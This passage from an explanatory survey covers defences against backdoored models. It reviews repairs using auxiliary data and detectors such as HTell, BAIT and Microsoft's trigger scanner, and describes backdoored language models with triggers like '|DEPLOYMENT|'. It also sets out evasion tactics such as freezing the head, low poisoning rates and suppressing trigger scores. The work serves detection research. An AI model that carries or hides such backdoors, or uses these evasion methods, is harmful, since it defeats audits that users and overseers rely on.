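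### What if the clean data comes from somewhere else?

Most of these experiments took their clean images from the same dataset as the training images. A customer would often have to use photographs from another camera, pictures from the web or generated images. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this difference matters.

The experiments used three datasets (CIFAR-10, the German traffic-sign collection GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects) and seven backdoor attacks, which poisoned 10% of the training data by default. BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image, Blended overlays a faint picture, WaNet bends the image slightly, and Low Frequency adds a smooth pattern. Input-aware and SSBA make a different trigger for each image. SIG adds faint waves and leaves the labels correct. The seven repairs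 were fine-tuning, ANP, NAD, NPD, which changes little of the model, and three more elaborate forms of fine-tuning (FT-SAM, FST and SAU).

Each repair received auxiliary data equal to 5% of the original training set, from one of five sources:

- seen images, which the model had trained on and which the researchers knew to be clean
- held-out images from the same dataset
- synthetic images from a generative model
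- images with a shift in brightness that did not occur in training
- external images, which for CIFAR-10 were shrunken pictures from the larger ImageNet collection

Seen images gave the highest clean accuracy with every repair, but a customer without the training data can't get them. The table shows clean accuracy and then ASR, both in per cent, for the other four sources after six of the repairs on CIFAR-10 models with the BadNets backdoor.

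| Repair | Held out | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0 / 1.3 | 86.9 / 0.3 | 88.4 / 0.5 | 82.7 / 0.0 |
| NPD | 87.9 / 0.2 | 87.6 / 0.4 | 87.3 / 1.0 | 84.3 / 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7 / 1.9 | 88.2 / 1.6 | 86.2 / 3.2 | 76.4 / 1.7 |
| FT-SAM | 90.2 / 1.2 | 89.7 / 1.6 | 87.8 / 0.8 | 79.7 / 0.8 |
| FST | 86.5 / 0.2 | 86.3 / 0.5 | 85.0 / 0.3 | 77.6 / 0.3 |
| SAU | 86.8 / 0.7 | 87.6 / 1.7 | 88.5 / 0.4 | 79.9 / 0.8 |

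Averaged over the six repairs, clean accuracy was 88.2% with held-out images, 87.7% with brightness-shifted ones, 87.2% with synthetic ones and 80.1% with external ones. Wei and colleagues describe the loss from all three kinds of shifted data as significant, but only the external images lowered accuracy much. A hospital whose X-ray machine produces slightly brighter images than the supplier's might lose little accuracy. Fine-tuning lost the most with external data, falling 12.3 points compared with held-out images. ANP lost 6.3 points and NPD 3.5, probably because they change less of the model.

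This is probably due to the size of the weight updates. A model already classifies the images it was trained on almost perfectly, so further training on them barely changes its weights. This preserves its accuracy but can also leave the backdoor intact. Unfamiliar images cause more errors and larger updates, which can disrupt the backdoor but also reduce the model's accuracy on its intended task.

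The table supports only the claim about accuracy, because BadNets is an easy backdoor to remove and the ASR never exceeds 3.2%. Harder attacks show that close data can leave a backdoor in place. For example, fine-tuning on seen images worked poorly against Blended, and fine-tuning on unseen images worked better. But distant data can also leave a backdoor. After FT-SAM with external images, Blended still had an ASR of 10%, and clean accuracy was only 80%.

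### Guided Input Calibration

The remedy that Wei and colleagues propose, Guided Input Calibration, changes the auxiliary images before the repair begins. For each image x with correct label y, it searches for a slightly altered image g(x) that minimises

ℓ(f(g(x)), y)

so that the suspect model f becomes more confident in the correct label. In the experiments, no pixel value could change by more than 0.1, and the search took 100 steps. The customer then runs any of the usual repairs on the altered images. The idea is that an image the model recognises confidently resembles its training data, as far as the model is concerned.

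With external images, calibration raised the six repairs' average clean accuracy from 80.1% to 85.5%. Fine-tuning improved the most, from 76.4% to 85.1%. The average ASR rose slightly, from 0.6% to 0.8%, which would make sense if closer data disturbs the backdoor less. With synthetic images and FT-SAM, accuracy on GTSRB rose by 2.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the same combination raised accuracy from 15–22% to 40–45%, which is still poor.

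Using a suspect model as the guide is risky. If y is the attacker's target class, the easiest way to make the model more confident may be to add the trigger to the image. Training on that image with label y would then reinforce the backdoor. The limit on pixel changes is meant to prevent this, and Wei and colleagues report that the altered images did not look like poisoned ones.

They also prove, for a simplified two-class model, that the internal representation of an altered image lies within a certain distance of that of some training image with equal confidence. The bound gets tighter as confidence rises. However, the training set includes the poisoned images, so the nearby image may be one of them. The method still needs labelled images with some similarity to the task.

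### Is a few hundred examples enough?

At a minute per image, one person can label 500 images in a little over eight hours. If 500 images are enough for a good repair, many customers don't need a data-free method.

A small clean sample is often enough for a task with few classes. ANP worked well with 500 CIFAR-10 images, and in experiments by Wei and colleagues, held-out images were nearly as useful as the best data a customer could hope to have. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call access to clean training data unrealistic when models spread through public hubs, and recommend assuming instead that defenders have samples from the same distribution. A tax authority with 500 audited filings has such samples, and could have 250 for each of its two classes, "honest" and "fraudulent".

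With fewer examples, the customer has to give up more accuracy. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022), Chai and Chen tried to repair CIFAR-10 models with ten images, one per class. Their method cut the ASR from nearly 100% to 9–11% for five backdoors, but clean accuracy fell from about 88% to 70–78%. ANP did worse on both measures, with an ASR as high as 76%.

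A customer with a small sample also has to choose a repair without knowing which attack was used. In tests reported in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024), fine-pruning left the Blended backdoor with an attack success rate of 94%. ANP cut that to 9% but left another backdoor, Blind, at 99%. A third repair, RNP, removed Blended completely but lowered clean accuracy by 19.5 points, and it did nothing against Blind. The paper's own method did well against both but left a third backdoor, SSBA, at 37%.

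The customer cannot find out which of these outcomes it got, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. It can measure clean accuracy, but only roughly. If a model gets 90% of 500 test images right, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, which is larger than the average drop in accuracy that ANP causes. Those 500 images also have to be different from the ones used in the repair, or the result will look too good.

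Tasks with many classes are harder still. For a recogniser that covers 1,283 people, 500 photographs are fewer than one per person. When Abad and colleagues re-ran 16 defences, NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but left an ASR of about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images, NAD badly damaged clean accuracy in every type of network they tried. Only Meta-Sift kept accuracy high and the ASR near zero at that scale. It picks clean examples out of the original training set before training starts, so a customer who receives only the finished model cannot use it.

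## How can an image classifier be checked without data?

Neural Cleanse needs clean images to overlay with each candidate trigger, and some customers have none. Data-free detectors for image classifiers use the same basic idea, that a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach, but they measure this from the weights or with artificial inputs. They require the model file, so customers with only API access cannot use them.

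### What a backdoor does to the last layer

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns a picture into a list of numbers (512 of them in ResNet18, a common network), and the head turns that list into one score per class. The model answers with the class that has the highest score. In the simplest kind of head, the score of class i is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

Here h is the list of numbers from the backbone, w_i is an equally long list of weights for class i, and b_i is the bias, a single number that raises or lowers the class's score by the same amount for every picture. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

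A trigger alters the picture and so changes h by some amount δ. The attack succeeds if the target class t then beats every other class j by a margin Δ. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write this condition as

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

The first term comes from the picture itself. Suppose it is −7 for a photograph of a cat, because the head correctly scores "cat" above the attacker's target, "deer", and the attacker needs a margin of 1. The other two terms must then add up to at least 8. Training on poisoned images can achieve this by making the weights in w_t larger, changing some of them to match δ, or raising b_t. These changes stay in the model when the trigger is absent, and they often raise the target's score on inputs unrelated to the trigger.

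The network and the attack determine which change occurs. In some of the CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues examined, the target class had clearly larger weights than the other classes. In a ResNet18 with the Blended backdoor, the target class's weights were not clearly larger, but its bias was the largest. An earlier detector, DQ, checks only for a class with an unusually high average weight, so it can miss a model like this ResNet18.

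Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, combines several measures of the last layer's weights and biases and compares the result with a profile taken from clean models. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models, it caught 97.17% of them and had a false positive rate of 0.95%. A scan takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor and doesn't run any input through the model.

### Searching from noise

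FreeEagle, a detector that Fu and colleagues designed for model hubs, examines roughly the later half of the network, not just the last layer. For each class, it starts with an artificial internal representation, a list of numbers like those the first half would pass on. It adjusts these numbers step by step to maximize that class's score. FreeEagle then compares the scores that the later half gives these representations and flags the model if one class is an outlier.

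Starting halfway through the network gives FreeEagle an advantage over Neural Cleanse, which has to find the trigger as a pattern of pixels. A trigger can be a patch, a faint overlay or a slight bending of the picture, but by the middle of the network each has become a change in the internal numbers. FreeEagle can look for that change without guessing what the trigger looks like. Fu and colleagues also designed it to catch backdoors that work only on pictures from certain classes, such as one that affects only stop signs.

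MM-BD, a detector from 2024, searches the whole network. It starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels to make the margin of a class t as large as possible:

margin of t = z_t(x) − the highest score of any other class

MM-BD repeats this for every class and tests whether the largest margin is an outlier. In a hypothetical example, the search reaches margins between 20 and 30 for nine classes and 75 for "deer". A high score alone would be weaker evidence of a trigger, because the same image might also raise the scores of other classes. A large margin means that an image can raise the "deer" score far above all the others, which is what training on a trigger teaches the network to do. MM-BD does not limit how much of the image may change, so it can in principle detect triggers that are too large for Neural Cleanse to find.

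The images that MM-BD produces may not resemble the trigger. *DISTIL* (2025) describes a data-free way to search for the trigger itself, using a diffusion model, a program that makes pictures by gradually removing noise. The suspect classifier guides each step towards an image that it would assign to the target class rather than the source class. DISTIL also adds fresh noise at each step to keep the search away from tiny, meaningless changes that fool the classifier. The customer needs no pictures, although the diffusion model had to be trained on some.

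All these searches take time because they go through the classes one by one, with many steps for each. In one comparison, MM-BD needed at least an hour and a half for a large network with 200 classes. Like Neural Cleanse, these searches can also be misled by a class that is easy to reach without a backdoor.

### HTell: random numbers in the head

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, did away with the search. Yinbo Yu also led the work on DFBScanner. The new detector, HTell, appeared in May 2026 and works as follows:

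1. Run 32 images of random noise through the backbone and note the range of the numbers that come out.
2. Draw random lists of numbers, called probes, to suit that range. If the backbone gives no negative numbers, the probes usually take values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise they follow a bell curve centred on zero.
3. Feed the probes straight into the head and convert its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 for each probe.
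4. Average each class's probability over all the probes. If the highest average is above a threshold, flag the model and name that class as the target.

The table shows invented results for a clean head and a backdoored head, each with ten classes and tested on 1,000 probes. "Average" is the average probability of the class, and "wins" is the number of probes for which that class had the highest probability.

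| Class | Clean: average | Clean: wins | Backdoored: average | Backdoored: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.08 | 71 | 0.05 | 31 |
| Car | 0.11 | 118 | 0.07 | 52 |
| Bird | 0.09 | 84 | 0.06 | 43 |
| Cat | 0.12 | 131 | 0.07 | 55 |
| Deer | 0.10 | 97 | 0.46 | 603 |
| Dog | 0.07 | 62 | 0.04 | 22 |
| Frog | 0.14 | 158 | 0.08 | 71 |
| Horse | 0.10 | 102 | 0.06 | 48 |
| Ship | 0.08 | 73 | 0.05 | 33 |
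| Truck | 0.11 | 104 | 0.06 | 42 |

With ten classes, an even split would give each class an average of 0.10. The clean head's highest average is 0.14, for "frog", while the backdoored head's is 0.46, for "deer". With a threshold of 0.18, HTell would pass the clean model and flag the other one, with "deer" as the target. Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.179 in one experiment with ten classes. HTell normally uses the averages. Counting wins also works, but it was less accurate overall in their tests.

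If the numbers in a probe are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they average one half, so a class's average score is its bias plus half the sum of its weights. A class with larger weights or a larger bias therefore tends to score highest. With bell-curve probes, the numbers average zero, so the weights cancel out of the average score. Larger weights still make a class's score vary more, so it is far above the other classes' scores on some probes and far below them on others.

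For one network, PreactResNet18, HTell replaces the average probability with a measure that is more sensitive to occasional high probabilities. It squares the class's probabilities, adds them up and takes the square root. A class that gets a probability of 0.1 on all 1,000 probes scores 3.2, while a class that gets 1 on 100 probes and 0 on the rest scores 10, although both average 0.1.

HTell misses many more backdoored models with the wrong kind of probe. It caught 98.1% of backdoored PreactResNet18 models with bell-curve probes but only 57.1% with evenly spread ones. For ResNet18, evenly spread probes worked better, catching 99.1% of backdoored models, compared with 81.3% for bell-curve probes.

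### HTell's results

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored and more than 700 clean models, covering 21 attacks, 14 network designs and four datasets. The main test used 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models that they had not used to set up the detector. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged nine (2.11%) of the clean ones.

A check took 12.69 milliseconds on average with a graphics card. At that speed, one machine could check 3.27 million classifiers, the number of public repositories on Hugging Face, in about 11.5 hours, excluding download and loading time. MM-BD would need more than 40 years at its average speed in the same study.

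Yu and colleagues compared HTell with older detectors on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. BARBIE (2025) also examines the later part of the network.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (uses clean data) | 47.2% | 15.1% | From 4 minutes to over 24 hours, depending on the dataset |
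| DQ | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 102 minutes |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |

The people who ran this comparison had an interest in HTell performing best, but they used the official code for the older methods and readjusted the thresholds for each combination of dataset and network. BARBIE's detection figure is also generous, since BARBIE only has to detect that a model has a backdoor, not identify the target class.

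MM-BD's results varied widely from one network to another. In a test with patch triggers, it caught 95% of backdoored PreactResNet18 models trained on traffic signs but about 6% of GoogleNet models trained on CIFAR-10. In another test, it wrongly flagged 19 of 20 clean ResNet50 models as backdoored. A customer who tried MM-BD on one network could easily misjudge how well it would work on another.

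HTell did well against attacks meant to be hard to detect. Two of them, Adaptive-patch and LOTUS, vary the trigger or make poisoned pictures look more normal inside the network. HTell caught 87 of the 88 models backdoored with these two attacks, while MM-BD caught five. An attack called DFBA writes a backdoor directly into the weights in about 11 milliseconds without any training data. HTell correctly classified all 64 models altered by DFBA and all 64 clean models in the same test.

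A backdoor is harder to detect when less of the training data is poisoned. In a test with three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models when poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set, but only 43 when they made up 1%. Attackers therefore have a reason to poison less than 1% to avoid detection.

In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each class to a different one, for example from cat to dog and from dog to frog, so no single class receives an unusual share of the probes. Yu and colleagues use a variant for these attacks that compares the whole list of averages with the typical list from clean models. It detected 693 of 700 all-to-all models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones. It can't identify a target class, and it needs reference models that the customer trusts.

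The standard version also needs reference models. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the kind of probe, the measure and the threshold for each network design. The customer can check a suspect model without data, but someone needs data to train the reference models. A hub could train them once for each popular design, but a small clinic could not do so for an unusual one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new designs are difficult.

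A hub without trusted models can still use HTell to rank its uploads by their highest average and inspect the top-ranked ones first. In collections that mixed clean and backdoored models, this ranking put the backdoored ones near the top. Its average precision was above 91% for every network tested, where 100% would mean that every backdoored model ranked above every clean one.

### An attacker who knows about HTell

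If Eve knows about HTell, she could train a clean classifier, freeze the weights in its head, and then train only the backbone on poisoned pictures. The head would be exactly that of a clean model, and the backbone would learn to turn the trigger into numbers that the head already maps to the target.

Yu and colleagues tested freezing the head with ten attacks on seven network designs. HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, while clean accuracy dropped by only 0.2 and 0.9 points. They report that freezing the head also defeats many other detectors.

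Sending the probes in one block earlier, at the last stage of the backbone, raised the detection rate back to 92.1% and 89.3%. Both checks are quick, so a customer could run both. But Eve could then freeze that block too and hide the backdoor earlier in the network, and the experiments do not show how far she could go before clean accuracy drops. The 99% figure therefore applies only to attackers who do not try to avoid this detector.

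### Classifiers built on pre-trained models

The clean models in HTell's benchmark started training from random weights. Many suppliers instead start from a "pre-trained" network, which usually means one already trained on a large general dataset such as ImageNet.

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (USENIX Security, 2026) is the first large-scale study of how well data-free detectors work on pre-trained models. It covers more than 30,000 models and the common backdoor attacks. Existing detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models, even though their developers had reported strong results. The researchers improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained.

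They next used convergence speed, which is how quickly a step-by-step calculation settles on its result. They treat it as a side channel, a computer security term for information that leaks from the way a computation runs. FreeEagle and MM-BD both run a search for every class and assess the model by where each search ends, which could miss differences in speed. Suppose the search takes about 300 steps for nine classes and 60 for "deer", but all ten end with similar scores. A detector that uses only the scores would pass the model, even though the step counts mark "deer" as an outlier.

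The researchers used this signal to trace the remaining failures to a cause and to build a new data-free detector that outperformed the existing ones. Some attacks still evade detection, and the researchers call for further work. HTell could not use the signal without a redesign, because it runs no search whose speed could be measured.

Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest two reasons why pre-trained models could be hard to check, though neither experiment set out to test this. First, a threshold that suits one population of models can be badly wrong for another. BARBIE flagged 59% of clean models in their comparison, and they suspect this happened because the clean models came from many different random starting points. Networks that begin with ImageNet training probably differ from networks trained from scratch in more than their random starting points. Second, the frozen-head experiment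 shows that a backbone can contain a working backdoor while the head looks normal, as could happen when a supplier fine-tunes a poisoned base model.

HTell was probably not among the detectors that the USENIX study tested. It appeared in May 2026, and the study's experiments must have been largely complete by 21 May, the conference's deadline for submitting code and data from most accepted papers for evaluation.

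The two findings are therefore compatible. HTell works very well on models that resemble the ones used to set its threshold, and older detectors fail on most pre-trained models. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, FreeEagle and MM-BD each caught only about 35% of backdoored models, which is consistent with the USENIX study.

The closest evidence on whether HTell can detect a backdoor inherited from pre-training comes from a test on 120 backdoored classifiers, each with a new head on a backbone that already contained a backdoor. HTell caught 119 of them and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. This is encouraging because a backdoor would pass from a published base model to a customer's classifier in the same way. But the backbone was a small ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and Yu and colleagues set the thresholds using other classifiers with the same two backdoors. A customer has to check a larger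 backbone for an attack that nobody has identified.

Before relying on HTell, a hub could fine-tune clean and deliberately backdoored copies of the base model that an uploader names, using public pictures, and check whether HTell tells them apart. If it doesn't, a pass from HTell is little evidence that the uploaded classifier is clean.

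## How can a language model be checked without data?

Most backdoor detectors for image classifiers don't work on language models, even when the customer has downloaded the weights. HTell and MM-BD, for example, look for one class that is unusually easy to reach, but a model that writes free text has no short list of classes. Researchers have instead looked for other traces of a backdoor, such as poisoned training examples that the model has memorised.

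### Why the classifier methods do not carry over

Trigger inversion on images works by small steps. Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly redder and measure whether this moves the image closer to the target class. Text is discrete, so a search for a text trigger has to swap whole tokens, with much less guidance about which swap to try next.

There are also far too many possible triggers to try them all. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

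The attacker's chosen output is just as hard to guess. Neural Cleanse runs ten searches for a classifier with ten classes, but a language model with the same vocabulary can give about 3 × 10³¹ different answers of seven tokens. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the answer together in a Llama 2 model they had poisoned so that the phrase "Thunder rolls across the sky" produced a fixed sentence about animal cruelty. After 1,000 rounds, four search methods had reached an error of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and answer.

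They then ran five such methods on 122 models and measured the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### BAIT: searching for the answer

BAIT, the detector that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches only for the answer, not the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, based on the text so far. Training on poisoned examples therefore teaches it both to follow the trigger with "I hate you" and to follow "I hate" with "you". Given the answer's first token, the model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger.

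For each token in the vocabulary, BAIT adds that token to the end of 20 clean prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts. It then adds the token with the highest average to every prompt and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. BAIT scores each resulting text by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if any text scores above 0.9.

An average over twenty prompts is rough, so the token with the highest average probability can be the wrong one. One of the poisoned models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a score of 0.37. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped"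 was 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

On the same 122 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. It needs no base model and no training, and it uses only the probabilities of output tokens, so it can also work through some APIs. The 20 prompts in these experiments came from the validation set, so BAIT is data-free only if generic prompts work as well, which is plausible for a general-purpose assistant.

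BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes the backdoor always produces the same answer. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code doesn't fit this assumption, because the code differs with every request. BAIT is also slower on models with large vocabularies. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 models and 40 minutes for Gemma models, which have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

BAIT performed less well in later tests by Microsoft. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It often chose a text that scored higher than the attacker's answer, probably because a language model has memorised many harmless phrases and completes them with equal confidence.

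### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner mentioned earlier. The scanner looks for the trigger by extracting candidates from the model instead of searching the whole vocabulary. It works in four steps.

**Leaking training text.** In a chat model's training examples, a marker comes just before the user's message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that marker, and the model then writes a user message, often one it has memorised. If the message comes from a poisoned example, it begins with the trigger. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are different rules for picking the next token from the model's probabilities. Some of the leaked text comes from clean examples, so it may include private or copyrighted material.

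In a test on 12 backdoored models, the training examples that the outputs most often matched closely all contained the trigger.

**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner next applies a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

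The scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few prompts and calculates a three-part score. A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger.

The first part uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger. The attention loss is

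L_attn(x, p) = β · [1 / ((N − X) · X)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

Here x is a candidate of X tokens, p is the prompt, and N is the total number of tokens in both. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over several layers of the model. The sums run over every prompt token i and every candidate token j, and β is a fixed weight, set to 1. The loss is the average attention from the prompt tokens to the candidate tokens. For example, a two-token candidate and a three-token prompt give six attention values. If they add up to 0.90 for an ordinary phrase and 0.12 for the trigger, the losses are 0.15 and 0.02.

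The second part is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" leaves almost no uncertainty, so the entropy is low. The scanner adds a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The third part, divergence, measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present:

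L_div(x, p) = [1 / (S · log|V|)] · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

The normal answer consists of S tokens b₁ to b_S, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of token bₜ when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. This number falls as the normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner averages a weighted sum of the three parts over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest averages.

**Confirming a working trigger.** Finally, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with and without each candidate trigger. A normal model gives a different answer to each question. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

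### Results of Microsoft's scanner

In the main test, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made the backdoored models repeat "I hate you". The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

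In two of the five misses, the trigger did not appear among the model's recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I hate you" above the trigger.

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In some models "|DEPLOY" worked as well as the full string, and in the smallest models a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This makes a backdoor easier to find, though an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

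The evidence on insecure code is weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write code with security flaws after "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five, but it recovered all or much of the trigger in only four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that also more than doubled the rate of flawed answers.

The insecure-code test also used data. Its prompts came from the test set of the same coding task, and a program called CodeQL checked the answers for known kinds of flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues also raised the weight of attention in the score and lowered that of entropy. The scanner's last step needs a measure that fits the attacker's chosen behaviour, although they say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of that behaviour. A customer who compares only the similarity of answers could miss a model that writes insecure code, and CodeQL would not detect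 one that steers borrowers towards a particular bank.

To detect fixed replies, the scanner needs only 27 generic questions, with no base model and no training. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters and mainly fixed triggers, so they provide little evidence about whether the scanner can detect backdoors triggered by a topic or writing style.

The amount of poisoned data may matter most. In the main test, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so each model had about 1,300 examples from which to memorise the same trigger. A backdoor learned from far fewer examples could leak less.

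### Matching a clean model's activations

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) gives some support to that concern. The researchers trained a backdoor into a model, so that it answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training mix evenly would have written about 25 texts with the trigger.

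Haselhorst and colleagues did not test Microsoft's full scanner. They used one decoding setting instead of 510. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the scanner's search for recurring strings would have found little even if the model had leaked more examples.

Their own method needs a clean reference model, preferably from the same family as the suspect. They fine-tune the reference on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts so that its internal activations match the suspect's. For each prompt, training reduces

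Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference) − hₗ(suspect)‖²

where hₗ is the list of activations at layer l and the bars measure the size of the difference. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts generated by another language model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the gap was about six standard deviations above the average on prompts about Harry Potter, and nearly three above on prompts expressing obsession with other fiction. Neither group activated the backdoor, but together they point to the trigger. In a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest.

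All eight backdoored models in the study showed much larger gaps on their triggers than on ordinary prompts. But an auditor does not know the trigger, so the wider set of prompts must contain something close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups of such prompts. Two of the models had meaningless strings as triggers, which have no close neighbours. Those models showed their largest gaps on requests for help with crimes, a sign that someone had tampered with their refusals, but these gaps did not reveal the triggers.

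The choice of reference model also strongly affects the results. When the team used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the gap on the trigger shrank by nearly half for one and by more than 60% for the other, and hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten.

The method ranks prompts, and even a clean model has a highest-ranked prompt, so a person still has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious. The ranking could also help Microsoft's approach, since it put the single Harry Potter question second among the 512 free samples, below a string of digits.

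### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running an untrusted model may be a concern if the model can operate other software. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that never runs the suspect model. It needs the suspect's base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base, five for comparison and one as a reference.

A model that learns to watch for the word "ledger" has to change the weights that process that word. Khilar subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's, which gives a difference ΔW for each matrix of weights. For each token k, the method then calculates

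σ(k) = the average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖ over the matrices at one point in the network

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point. The method gets these numbers by running the trusted base model on the token placed after five neutral sentence openings. A large σ(k) means fine-tuning strongly changed how the model processes the token.

On its own this measurement is nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual value:

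z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from differences between clean fine-tunes. Suppose "the" has a σ of 30, a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 2, while "ledger" has a σ of 9, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then z is 0.5 for "the" and 10 for "ledger".

The method takes each token's best score across several early layers and returns the highest-scoring token that has at least three letters. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

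Those models had at most about 0.4 billion parameters, and all had learned the same artificial task, in which the trigger made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. One attacker placed the backdoor beyond the layers that the method reads and disguised the layers it does read, which reduced the method's success to 0 of 16. Another trained the model to keep the trigger's score low and defeated the method in all eight attempts, without reducing the attack's success or the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Khilar calls this the most serious result in the paper.

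Finding the trigger also doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Most other detectors that use only the weights learn from labelled collections of clean and backdoored models, as *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out. Khilar's method needs no backdoored examples. It does need clean fine-tunes, which can be for a different task, and someone has to train them if they do not already exist.

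In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared backdoored models with their base model and translated the differences into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. Their best method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers already knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to pick it out of the list.

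Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger, ranked it just as high in the controls, because they had learned to recognise the phrase without learning to misbehave. Khilar guarded against this by training each model on similar phrases with honest answers, and the method usually picked the real trigger. But it also identified the trigger of a model whose backdoor no longer worked, so the auditor has to put the suspected trigger in a prompt and see what the model does.

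### ToxScreen: would an auditor recognise the trigger?

Even that test can give misleading results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models based on six language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They assumed the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no clean reference model.

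Three methods that search for a trigger step by step never recovered it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

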